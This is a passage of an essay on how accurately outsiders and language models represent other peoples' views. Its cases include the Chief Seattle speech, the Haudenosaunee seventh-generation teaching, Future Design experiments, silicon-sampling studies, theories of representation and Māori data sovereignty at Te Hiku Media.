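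- In 1887 Henry Smith, a doctor and amateur poet, published what he said was a speech by Seattle from over thirty years earlier. Its subject is the decline of Seattle's people, whose "invisible dead" will still crowd the shores when the white settlers think they are alone.
- In 1932 John Rich reprinted it in a pamphlet and apparently added its famous last line, that there is no death, only a change of worlds.
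- In 1969 William Arrowsmith, a classicist in Texas, put Smith's Victorian prose into plainer English. He read his version to a large crowd on the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Kerr, in *Oft-quoted "Speech" of Chief Seattle a Myth*.
- In the winter of 1971–72 Ted Perry, who taught film and had heard Arrowsmith's reading, used the speech as a model for the script of *Home*, a film about ecology for the Southern Baptist Convention. The Museum of History and Industry in Seattle explains that the producer wanted a distinguished Indian chief to voice concern about the environment.

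Perry (1972), in *Chief Seattle's Speech*, kept a few of the older phrases, such as the remark that the whites have little need of the Indians' friendship, but most of the rest was new. Welch (2024), in *Interpretations of Chief siaʔɬs speech and character*, notes that the film version also changed what Seattle says about religion. In Smith's text, the white people's God has forsaken the Indians, while in the film both peoples have the same God, which suited a Baptist audience better.

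According to Kerr, Perry wanted to imagine what Seattle would say in the modern world. Such extrapolation isn't dishonest in a film script. The harm came when the film didn't name Perry as its writer, and people took the words for Seattle's own and then for a statement by Native Americans in general.

The change affects what readers learn about how Seattle's people saw the future. In Smith's version, Seattle expects his people to disappear but their dead to remain, so the land will never belong wholly to the newcomers. In Perry's version, which reflects what American environmentalists feared in 1972, all people share one earth and face the same danger.

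Smith's version is doubtful too. Clark found no notes, no text in Seattle's language and no mention of Smith among the witnesses at the treaty council, so he gave the Scottish verdict "Not proven". Smith's version also suited Americans in the 1880s, who were fond of stories about noble Indians who accepted that their race was dying, though the Duwamish and Suquamish are still there. Clark concludes from the official record that the real Seattle was "compliant and passive", but that record came through interpreters and from the side that wanted the land, which had its own reasons to make Seattle sound that way.

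Of the cases here, this one best supports the insiders' complaint. It is also nearly a textbook example of what Sardar called the More syndrome, because Americans used a foreign people to discuss their own troubles. But catching the error took no special insight. Anyone who knew the dates could spot it from the trains and buffalo, and a Seattle newspaper had traced the versions by 1975. The Washington State Library's *Chief Seattle Speech* page recommends a 1987 essay by Rudolf Kaiser, a German scholar, as the best account of how the error arose. The corrections didn't spread as far as the speech, which *Newsweek* was still debunking in 1992.

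### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations in what are now the United States and Canada. Their founder, whom they call the Peacemaker, gave them an oral constitution called the Great Law. According to a popular quotation, the Great Law requires leaders to consider how every decision will affect the next seven generations. An American company that sells detergent and nappies is named after this saying.

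Wood, in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, searched an English text of the Great Law and didn't find the saying about seven generations. He probably used the best-known version, which the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916 and Murphy reproduces in *About the Iroquois Constitution*. The number seven appears there as the thickness of a chief's skin, which must be "seven spans" so that he can bear anger and criticism. Wood suspected that someone had confused the two ideas or invented the saying, but he admitted that he hadn't been able to look much further.

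The same text clearly includes a duty to think about people who don't exist yet. When a new chief takes office, the others tell him to keep in view the coming generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". Under another section, the nations are to work together for the sake of future generations. Parker, who was of Seneca descent, drew on a manuscript by Seth Newhouse, an Onondaga chief, so the idea wasn't added by outsiders. TVO, an Ontario broadcaster, dates Newhouse's English version to 1885. In *Little Big Man* (2020), the Mohawk writer Doug George-Kanentiio quotes another telling, by the chief John Arthur Gibson. In that passage the arrangements last "through the generations", for as long as the grass grows, with no number of generations given.

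Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, does specify seven generations. *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation* (Lyons, 2008) recounts the Peacemaker's instructions, including to have skin seven spans thick and to decide "on behalf of the seventh generation coming". Lyons gives these as separate instructions, so he at least didn't confuse them. PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865* page quotes him on "the seven generations coming", which differs slightly because it includes everyone in between. He had written about the seventh generation by 1980, some years before the detergent company Seventh Generation was founded.

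The concern for the unborn is therefore well documented, and a recognised authority teaches the number today. It is unclear how old the number is. Its absence from one written text is weak evidence that the oral tradition lacked it, since different speakers tell that tradition differently. Lyons's word is good evidence of what Haudenosaunee people teach now, but weaker evidence of what their ancestors taught in 1500. If Haudenosaunee leaders did add the number in the twentieth century, it would still be theirs. Wood was right to doubt the quotation, but a planner who read no further than he did would have mistaken a current Haudenosaunee teaching for a marketing slogan and dismissed it.

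### Future Design

In March 2012 the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo discussed climate change and public debt over dinner with colleagues in Amherst, Massachusetts. The people who will live with the consequences aren't born yet and can't object. In *Beginning of Future Design*, Saijo recalls suggesting that some living people act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with everyone else. Laura Stranlund, a colleague's wife, then told him that the Iroquois already made decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation. He was astonished and spent much of the night reading about them online.

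Saijo's research group in Osaka, which founded the field of Future Design, called itself the Seventh-Generation Study Group, and the subtitle of its 2015 book is about thinking seven generations ahead. Saijo correctly quotes the line about faces beneath the ground, but he also writes that the Iroquois constitution had a mechanism for becoming people of the future. Parker's text of that constitution, the Great Law, contains no such mechanism. Chiefs must remember the unborn, but no one has to pretend to be one of them. Saijo seems to have read his own idea into the Great Law because he had just thought of it.

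He and his colleagues then tested the idea. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, had students at Kochi University of Technology play a game in which each group of three stood for a generation. The group had ten minutes to choose between two options and decide how to share the money. If *n* earlier generations in the same chain had chosen option A, the payments in yen were:

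- option A: 3,600 − 900*n*
- option B: 2,700 − 900*n*

Option A always gave a group 900 yen more than option B, but it took 900 yen from every later generation. Five generations that all chose A would get 9,000 yen in total (3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing), while five that all chose B would get 13,500 (2,700 each). Later groups could see what earlier groups had chosen but couldn't reward or punish them.

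The experiment put 180 students into twelve chains of five generations. Another 30 made up a sixth generation that only received money. In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This member still got a share of the present group's money, so had no financial reason to do this well. The instructions avoided the word "generation".

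| | With a representative of later groups | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose B | 21 of 35 (60%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Ordinary members who favoured B | 36 of 67 (54%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| Representatives who favoured B | 23 of 33 (70%) | – |
| Average discussion | 351 seconds | 211 seconds |

Judging by the ordinary members' figures, the representatives seem to have persuaded people instead of just adding a vote. Kamijo and colleagues also measured how much each student cared about others' outcomes. Among groups with at least one member who scored as less generous, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the nine without one. In groups of three generous students, the representative made little difference.

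Groups in the same chain could see each other's choices, so the 60 decisions weren't independent and the effective sample is smaller than 60. The reported probability of 1.9% that chance would produce such a gap was calculated as if they were independent. Among the twelve groups that went first in their chains and had nothing to copy, five of the seven with a representative chose B, compared with one of the five without. This points the same way, but twelve groups are very few. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have tried to please the professors who ran the experiment, and that participants could see the later generations sitting in the waiting room.

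Japanese towns have used the method anyway. Yahaba, in the north, held workshops in which some residents spoke as people of the future, and its mayor has declared it a Future Design town. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues asked people to consider rice policy from the viewpoint of 2050 (*Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, 2025).

So a method can work while misrepresenting its source. The students in Kochi didn't need to know anything about the Haudenosaunee, and the paper's argument doesn't mention them. The 60% and 28% would stay the same even if a historian proved that the number seven didn't come from the Haudenosaunee. People are more likely to forget that the experiment is no evidence about what the Haudenosaunee believe, and that a government doesn't include an Indigenous view just by adopting Future Design.

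The misreading may also have weakened the method. In the Great Law, the duty to the unborn belongs to chiefs whom the women of certain families choose, warn and can remove. The duty lasts as long as the chief holds office. Saijo's representatives speak for the future for ten minutes or a few workshops, and nobody can dismiss them for doing it badly. With more than one night's study of the Great Law, Saijo might also have borrowed its lasting duty and its provision for removal.

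Speaking for future people is also harder in practice than in the game. Everyone in the game knew that the later groups wanted more money, but a resident of Yahaba who speaks for the people of 2050 has to guess what they will want. Outsiders also have to guess when asked what a tradition's members would want from a technology they have never encountered.

### Features of the accounts that failed and held up

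Fluency helped less than one might expect. Mbiti, the only native speaker among the authors, made the broadest mistake. Going back to speakers for evidence and limiting the claim to one people seem to have mattered more. An account can be right even when its readers are eager to accept it, as Malotki's book mostly was when linguists who disliked Whorf's theory welcomed it. But eager readers kept the weak accounts in circulation long after someone had corrected them. Six accounts are too few to separate the effects of these features, and all but Perry's mainly describe a people rather than extend its ideas to anything new.

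| Account | Language skill | Checked with speakers | Scope | Who wanted it to be true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whorf on Hopi time | Partial | Mostly one man in New York | One people | Popular writers, later New Age readers | Strong claim wrong |
| Malotki on Hopi time | High | Yes, over four years | One people | Whorf's critics | Mostly right; tense disputed |
| Mbiti on African time | Native in Kikamba | Evidence from two languages | A continent | People explaining African poverty | Wrong about the Akan |
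| Perry's Chief Seattle | Worked from English | No | One man, taken for all Native Americans | Environmentalists | Invented |
| Núñez and Sweetser on Aymara time | Had help from an Aymara scholar | Yes, 30 people on film | One people | Journalists | Right, mainly for older speakers |
| Saijo on the Great Law | Worked from English | No | One confederacy | His own research group | Right about the duty, wrong about the mechanism |

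## How accurately people and language models predict the views of other groups

A few famous accounts can't show how often outsiders are wrong, but psychologists and computer scientists have studied accuracy more systematically. They ask people, and more recently language models, to predict what others think, then compare the predictions with what those others say about themselves.

### Imagining another person and asking them

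A foresight team that can't bring a Nigerian farmer to its workshop might ask the participants to imagine being one. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks or feels. About two-thirds of the 336 people who had such tests described to them beforehand expected it to help.

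In the first 15 experiments, participants judged which emotion a stranger's face or posture expressed, whether a smile was fake or whether someone was lying. In the next nine, most participants predicted what a romantic partner or a new acquaintance would think of things like films, jokes and paintings. The researchers told some participants in each experiment to imagine themselves in the other person's position, and let a control group use any strategy. When judging strangers in the first 15 experiments, participants given this instruction were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate than the control group. In the later nine, they were slightly less accurate on one measure and about as accurate on two others. Imagining the other person's position seemed to make people rely a little less on their own opinions, but whatever they used instead was no more accurate.

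The final experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

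| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's answers | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would give about three matches. The people who imagined their partner's day did little better, yet they expected more than 13.

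Asking partners about their views improved predictions only for the statements they had discussed. Predictors who had discussed half of the statements did as well on those as the people who had discussed them all, but no better than the control group on the rest. Eyal and colleagues expected this because the statements came from a set designed to be unrelated. Knowing what a partner thinks about police force, for example, does little to help predict whether they would like to spend a year in Paris. The values in a tradition are presumably more closely related than the items in a consumer survey, so an outsider who learns what Confucians think about parents may also learn something about what they would want from a household AI. But Confucius's story of the stolen sheep shows that even closely related values can conflict in a new case.

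These results don't count against MacIntyre's outsider, who spends years learning a tradition, because the participants imagined for only a few minutes and were predicting the views of individuals, not of another culture. Long acquaintance seemed to help in an experiment that used nearly the same statements. The control group's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.33 for romantic partners and only 0.07 for strangers.

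### What people believe about their own nation

People can report their own opinions well, but they may be poor judges of what their compatriots are like. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005), Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as one from anxious to calm. They compared these descriptions with scores from a personality test of the same 30 traits. The scores came from 25,732 people in 30 of the cultures who rated themselves, and from 11,479 people in 47 of the cultures who were rated by someone who knew them.

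The descriptions and the test results hardly matched. The median correlation for particular traits across cultures was 0.04, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In England, the students' description of a typical English person was closer to the opposite of the measured average than to the average itself. People also exaggerated the differences between cultures. The German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rated theirs, on a scale where ten points is one standard deviation. The largest measured difference on that trait between any two cultures was eight points.

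Individual students agreed with one another only modestly, but their average description was very stable and nearly the same for men and women. So a planner who surveyed 80 students in Jakarta and then another 80 would probably get the same description twice, and might take this as confirmation that it was accurate. Knowing two cultures didn't help much either. In earlier research that Terracciano and colleagues cite, people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines largely agreed on how typical Americans and Filipinos differ, but the two nations' test scores didn't show those differences.

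Critics object that the test may hide real differences that stereotypes get right, because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. If nearly everyone in Zurich is punctual, a fairly punctual Zuricher may report being average, and so may a much less punctual person in a city where most people are late. Steven Heine and colleagues supported this objection in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008). They found that signs of a conscientious country, such as accurate public clocks, correlated with beliefs about national character but not with what people reported about themselves or their peers.

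Terracciano and colleagues had already replied that national averages differ systematically, whereas they would be about the same if people only compared themselves with their neighbours, and that self-reports agree with reports by others. This answers the extreme version of the objection, but local standards could still have some effect, because people who rate a friend probably use the same standard as the friend does. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* tested the standards directly by having people in each country rate the same fictional characters. The ratings were similar across countries, which weakens the objection for this trait but does not explain the clock results.

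The study is therefore good evidence that members of a group can agree about their own people and still be wrong, but it doesn't prove that they usually are. It also measured temperament, which is quite different from a conception of the future. A Shia jurist in Qom could misjudge how anxious the average Iranian is and still know exactly what Shia law says about debts to the dead.

### Language models that answer as members of a group

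Researchers now use language models as substitutes for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They assign the model a persona, such as a woman in her thirties in Jordan, and ask it to answer as that person. If the answers were accurate, planners could quickly learn the views of many peoples.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared such personas with 3,200 people in the United States. It covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Members of each group answered open questions, such as ones about immigration or what it is like to be a woman in American society, as themselves. Other people answered as if they belonged to the group. For example, sighted people answered as people with impaired vision. Four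 models from 2023 or earlier also answered: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models.

Misportrayal means that a model's answers are more like outsiders' imitations of a group than like what its members say. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings were close together, and checked whether each model answer was nearer to the closest member's answer or to the closest imitation. With five other measures and four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about what life is like. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked to answer as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 began an answer on immigration by mentioning that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

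Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Text on the web rarely shows who wrote it, and text that names an identity is often written by people outside the group. This would explain why the problem also affects White people, who seldom mention being White. It also explains why using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of "Black man" usually moved the answers closer to those of Black men, though not all the way. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the researchers found no misportrayal.

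Flattening means a model's answers vary less than those of the group's members. The researchers measured how much the 100 answers from each source differed from one another. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers typically fell into only three. Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

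Flattening may be the worse fault for someone planning to consult other traditions. A misportrayed group can at least object, but flattening makes a group seem to have a single view and hides disagreements such as the dinner guests' argument with Pechawis about whether AIs could be kin. The study doesn't show how large either fault is outside the United States. The researchers expected both faults to persist in models that learn from web text in the same way, and they doubted that such text could represent cultures that rely on speech or the 37% of people who had never been online.

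### Newer models and more countries

Tests from 2026 cover newer models and many more countries. Most compare the models' multiple-choice answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which has for decades asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and work.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. The average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen.

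Earlier studies found that models mostly answered like Americans and Protestant Europeans, so models have probably become better at predicting the average opinions of countries with good surveys, as long as the prompt names the country. But the studies score models in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly to establish a trend. Some of the improvement may also come from memorization, since the survey's results are public and may be in the models' training data.

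The remaining errors vary by population. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries, models simulated richer and more technologically advanced populations more accurately. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the five places that the models in Daryani and colleagues' study located least accurately, while Iran was the one they located most accurately. National averages can also hide errors about minorities. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44.

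Asking in the local language does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to local views. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages. Changing only the language moved three of the models slightly further from the views of the people who speak it. Jian and colleagues found that local languages generally helped, but not with every model. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, how the question was put mattered more. In all 13 combinations of language and country, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to the surveyed answers when they predicted what someone there would say than when they played that person. Qwen did so in 11 combinations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only seven. This loosely resembles the result with couples, in which pretending to be someone was also a poor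 way to find out what they think.

A model can also get a country's average right while predicting the views of individuals there poorly. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models the profiles of real survey respondents from 30 European countries and asked 42 questions. With only age and gender in the profile, the models' ranking of countries was unrelated to the real one (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, but adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent gain. The models were almost useless at predicting individuals' answers. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's opinions than any version of the models did. Larger models might do better, but planners should rely on one only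 if its estimates are more accurate than those averages.

Chuyao Wang points out that a model may have learned what people say about a country instead of what its people think. When the two agree, it is hard to tell which the model has learned, but research on national character suggests that they often differ.

Language models still flatten differences within countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that simulated answers cluster much more tightly than those of a country's real population. None of these newer tests repeats the comparison with outsiders' imitations, so they don't show whether misportrayal has decreased.

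These tests also provide little evidence about conceptions of the future or the views of small Indigenous peoples, the two subjects that matter most here. The values survey has a few questions that touch on the future, such as whether more respect for authority would be a good change. Wedgwood and colleagues mention that GPT-5.4 overestimated how optimistic Latin Americans are about science and technology, an error that could easily mislead someone planning for AI. But no question in these tests covers how people understand time or what they think they owe their descendants. None of the tests measures accuracy separately for a small Indigenous people. Chile is one of Daryani and colleagues' 40 countries, but a typical survey of 1,000 Chileans would include only about ten Aymara, and a model could be wrong about all ten without noticeably changing its score.

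### Values that change

Planning for what a people would want from AI in 2050 requires knowing how their views might change, as well as what they think now. Daryani and colleagues came closest to testing whether models can predict such change by asking the same models about earlier years, back to 1999. In ten countries, views had shifted clearly in one direction over that time. The models' answers shifted in roughly the right direction, but only 45% to 68% as far, depending on the model. Only Gemini's answers consistently matched the timing of the changes to some extent.

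The six countries whose views had reversed direction, including Zimbabwe, India and South Korea, were even harder for the models to predict. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model produced predictions that turned sharply at the right time and moved at least half as far as the country's views had. When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to seven years older than the latest one, and naming the latest year barely helped.

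These changes had already happened, and accounts of them could have been in the models' training data. Stronger models released since then may recall more of this history, but predicting a future change in Zimbabweans' views is harder than recalling a past one.

### The missing answer key

All these tests compare predictions with known answers, such as what Jordanians told a survey about religion. Researchers can't check a claim about what Jordanians would want in a world where AI does most of the work, because no Jordanian has lived in one. They also can't check a model's account of how it would reinterpret Confucianism if it were almost all-powerful, though they can see how much the answers vary.

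Asking members of a group directly doesn't fully solve this. A woman in Amman can say what she thinks of a hypothetical machine, but she might change her mind after arguing about it with her sisters or living with it for a year. Sometimes a group doesn't have a view yet, as with Jewish law on light switches before rabbis had debated them.

Waiting to see whether a prediction is right also has a problem, because acting on the prediction can change the people it is about. Suppose a company guesses that Confucian families want a household AI that never contradicts the father, and sells millions of units. If the families approve of the AI 20 years later, the guess may have been right, or they may just have got used to it.

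Researchers could still get closer than any of these studies by using a question that is new to a community but that its members can settle soon. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) offers a partial model. It divides a survey's questions into two sets and has language models predict each person's answers to one set from their answers to the other. A version for traditions could take the Balinese family with a digital mind trained on a dead grandmother's letters:

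1. Researchers ask 400 people in one district about familiar matters, such as names, ancestors and offerings for machines.
2. They give the answers to several predictors: Balinese people from the same district, foreign scholars who speak Balinese, foreigners who know nothing about Bali, and language models. Each predicts what share of the 400 would let the digital mind take the grandmother's title.
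3. The researchers divide the 400 at random into two halves. Each half discusses the case separately for a few weeks and then votes.
4. They compare the votes with the predictions, and with a simple guess such as the result of a similar vote in a neighbouring district.

Comparing two random halves of the district shows how accurate a prediction can be expected to be. In Chuyao Wang's European data, two random halves of the respondents ranked countries almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.98. The halves might agree much less when people have to debate a new case. If 70% of one half would give the digital mind the title and only 40% of the other half would, a predictor who is wrong by 30 points has done no worse than someone who used one half's answer to predict the other's.

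Such a test would cover only a slightly unfamiliar situation, because people in Bali already have computers and grandmothers, and the vote would be about a single digital mind. They might decide quite differently in a world where digital minds outnumber people.

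## Who may speak for a people when AI is governed

An outsider who could predict exactly how the Balinese would vote would still have no right to vote for them. Similarly, a woman who knows which candidate her husband prefers has no right to vote on his behalf unless he appoints her as his proxy, which some countries, such as Britain, allow.

Suppose an AI planner in Washington has studied Buddhist texts for years and writes a scenario for 2060 in which companies have given up products that feed craving and AI assistants help people to want less. Monks from three countries read the draft and find no mistakes in its Buddhism. The planner calls it "the Buddhist scenario", and an official presents it at a policy meeting as one of five scenarios. People at the meeting may learn something true about Buddhism. But if they treat the scenario as what Buddhists want, they give weight to a position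 that none of the world's 300 million or more Buddhists asked the planner to present.

### Standing for people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses in which one person can represent others. Someone can stand for a group by resembling it, as a good sample of voters resembles the electorate, or by symbolizing it, as a king symbolizes a country. Someone can also act for a group by pursuing its interests while staying responsive to its members. A lawyer can act for a client without resembling the client, but the client must be able to object, and a lawyer who goes against the client's wishes owes the client a good reason.

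The planner doesn't resemble most Buddhists but could still try to act for them, for instance by arguing at the meeting against apps that exploit compulsive users. But the planner isn't responsive to them. A nun in Sri Lanka probably won't hear about the scenario, and if she did and disliked it, she would have no way to make the planner change it. Replacing the planner with a colleague who practises Zen in Seattle would improve the resemblance but give the nun no more influence. Pitkin was wary of relying on resemblance because it shows what representatives are like, not what they will do.

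Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, defended resemblance in particular circumstances. Having members of a group represent it has costs. It can suggest that all members share some essence, and voters may watch a representative less closely because that person looks like them. Mansbridge thought that these costs are most worth paying in four contexts:

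- Members of the group mistrust outsiders, so they communicate better with one of their own.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken clear positions on it.
- Others have long kept the group out of power, and people doubt that its members are fit to rule.
- Members of the group don't regard the government as legitimate.

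Mansbridge's example of an uncrystallized interest comes from 1993, when Carol Moseley Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. Another senator had attached an amendment renewing the design patent for an emblem that included a Confederate flag. No candidate had campaigned on the issue. Moseley Braun noticed the amendment, saw what it meant and persuaded the Senate to reject it.

Nearly every tradition has yet to work out its interests in advanced AI. If someone at the meeting asks whether Buddhists would object to deleting a digital mind, the written scenario may not contain an answer. A Buddhist participant might not know either, but would be more likely to see why the question is difficult and to know whom to ask.

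The other three contexts apply to some Buddhists and not to others. Buddhists make up the great majority in Thailand and have run the country for centuries, while Tibetans in China have grounds to claim all four. So Mansbridge's conditions support a seat for Tibetans more strongly than a seat for "Buddhism". In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge also welcomes an emphasis on the experiences representatives share with their constituents, not only on visible characteristics. That makes elite capture of a Tibetan seat harder, for example by someone with a Tibetan surname who has spent an entire career in California.

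### Speaking for others and declining to

Outsiders often respond to such arguments by deciding to speak only for themselves. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) took seriously two reasons for doing so. A speaker's social position affects how an audience understands the words, and privileged people who speak for others often strengthen the hierarchy they meant to oppose. The essay cites Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the first person about the lives of Native women. Some Native writers asked her to "move over" because books like hers made it harder for Native women's own books to find readers.

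But Alcoff rejected a general rule of silence. Her essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others" describes a white male theorist whose audience was looking forward to a lecture on a political debate. He said that, as a white man, he was not qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. Many of the women and members of minorities in the audience were disappointed.

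Alcoff gave several arguments against retreating to speaking only for oneself. Doing so can abandon people who have no one else to defend them. It depends on people being able to say things that concern only themselves, although almost any statement about how to live affects others. It can also be a way to avoid criticism, since someone who claims to express only a personal view can't be wrong about anyone else. Alcoff thought that people who want to speak for others should instead examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to and what effect their words will have.

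If the planner withdrew the Buddhist scenario, the officials would have a narrower set of ideas. The four remaining scenarios probably rest on assumptions common in Washington and San Francisco, though nobody has labelled them "Californian". The planner would do better to keep the Buddhist scenario, attach a name to it, say which texts it uses and where the monks disagreed, and ask the organisers to invite a Buddhist group to criticise it. Some projects begin by asking religious groups for their own visions, as the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has done.

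A disclaimer might not work, though. The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies informal political representatives, who speak or act for a group although no regular procedure has chosen them. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives as examples Greta Thunberg, for young people, and the only Black person in a room, when others treat that person as speaking for all Black people. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a group's representative just by treating them as one. Townsend and Lupin point out that this can continue even when both the person and the group deny it. The official who writes "Buddhist view" on a slide is therefore partly responsible for the result, even if the planner put a disclaimer in the scenario's first paragraph.

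### Consent and refusal

Indigenous peoples have developed the most detailed rules about permission, after long experience of outsiders taking their land and knowledge. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should seek free, prior and informed consent before they adopt laws or approve projects that affect these peoples. Consent is free if nobody has coerced the community, prior if it comes before the decision, and informed if the community knows what the project involves. States should seek it through institutions the people have chosen themselves. The Declaration also recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

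The Declaration isn't a treaty, and states often ignore it. New Zealand voted against it and endorsed it only in 2010, although Māori had been instrumental in drafting it, as Te Ao Māori News' *Why should Māori care about the United Nations Indigenous Forum* (2026) notes. Lawyers disagree about whether a people can stop a project by withholding consent, because the text directs states to consult "in order to obtain" consent but doesn't specify what happens if they fail.

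Consent is harder to apply to AI than to mining. A mining company has to come to a particular place, so the people there know whom to refuse. An AI developer can copy text in a language from the web without its speakers noticing. The developer can't easily remove that text from a model after training, so consent given then is worth much less.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. If an archive of Māori speech followed only FAIR, a company could easily use it to build and sell a Māori chatbot. Under CARE, Māori should benefit from the archive and decide who may use it. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, by Park and Gio Lugo Miole (2026), likewise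 calls for Indigenous peoples to have authority over how AI systems use their languages and knowledge.

Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar, and K. Wayne Yang argued in *R-Words: Refusing Research* (2014) that universities don't deserve some kinds of knowledge. They also objected that researchers tend to ask oppressed people only about their pain, and argued that a community may need something other than research. In their view, refusal can be productive because it can lead researchers to study the institution that wanted the knowledge instead of the people who withheld it.

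This could affect even the Buddhist scenario. Tibetan teachers traditionally reserve some tantric practices for initiated students, although translations of many of the texts are now in bookshops. A planner who used these texts to enrich the scenario might describe the practices correctly and still do something the teachers had asked outsiders not to do. Leaving them out would make the scenario less complete, but the teachers might find that acceptable. Secrecy can also protect the people who control it, however. Members of a community may disagree about what to withhold, and those who would benefit from disclosure may not be the ones who decide.

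### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition software for te reo Māori, the Māori language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the broadcaster gathered the data. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders, who came to the station to read phrases aloud. It then held a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. The software reached 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026).

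Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that technology companies wanted to buy the rights and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, who worked at Te Hiku, said that outsiders had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and now wanted to sell it back as a service. Te Hiku uses a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings and that the licence forbids uses such as discrimination. Outside partners must also accept the licence. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a rule that every product must benefit Māori people. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku connects guardianship with Māori self-determination.

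The licence protects only what Te Hiku holds, so Te Hiku could refuse to sell its own recordings but couldn't stop someone else from building a Māori speech tool. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition tool trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Business Day's *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, over four times as much as Te Hiku's campaign collected in its ten days. The Papa Reo project, which Te Hiku leads, asked in a post who had given the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to release something made from it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*).

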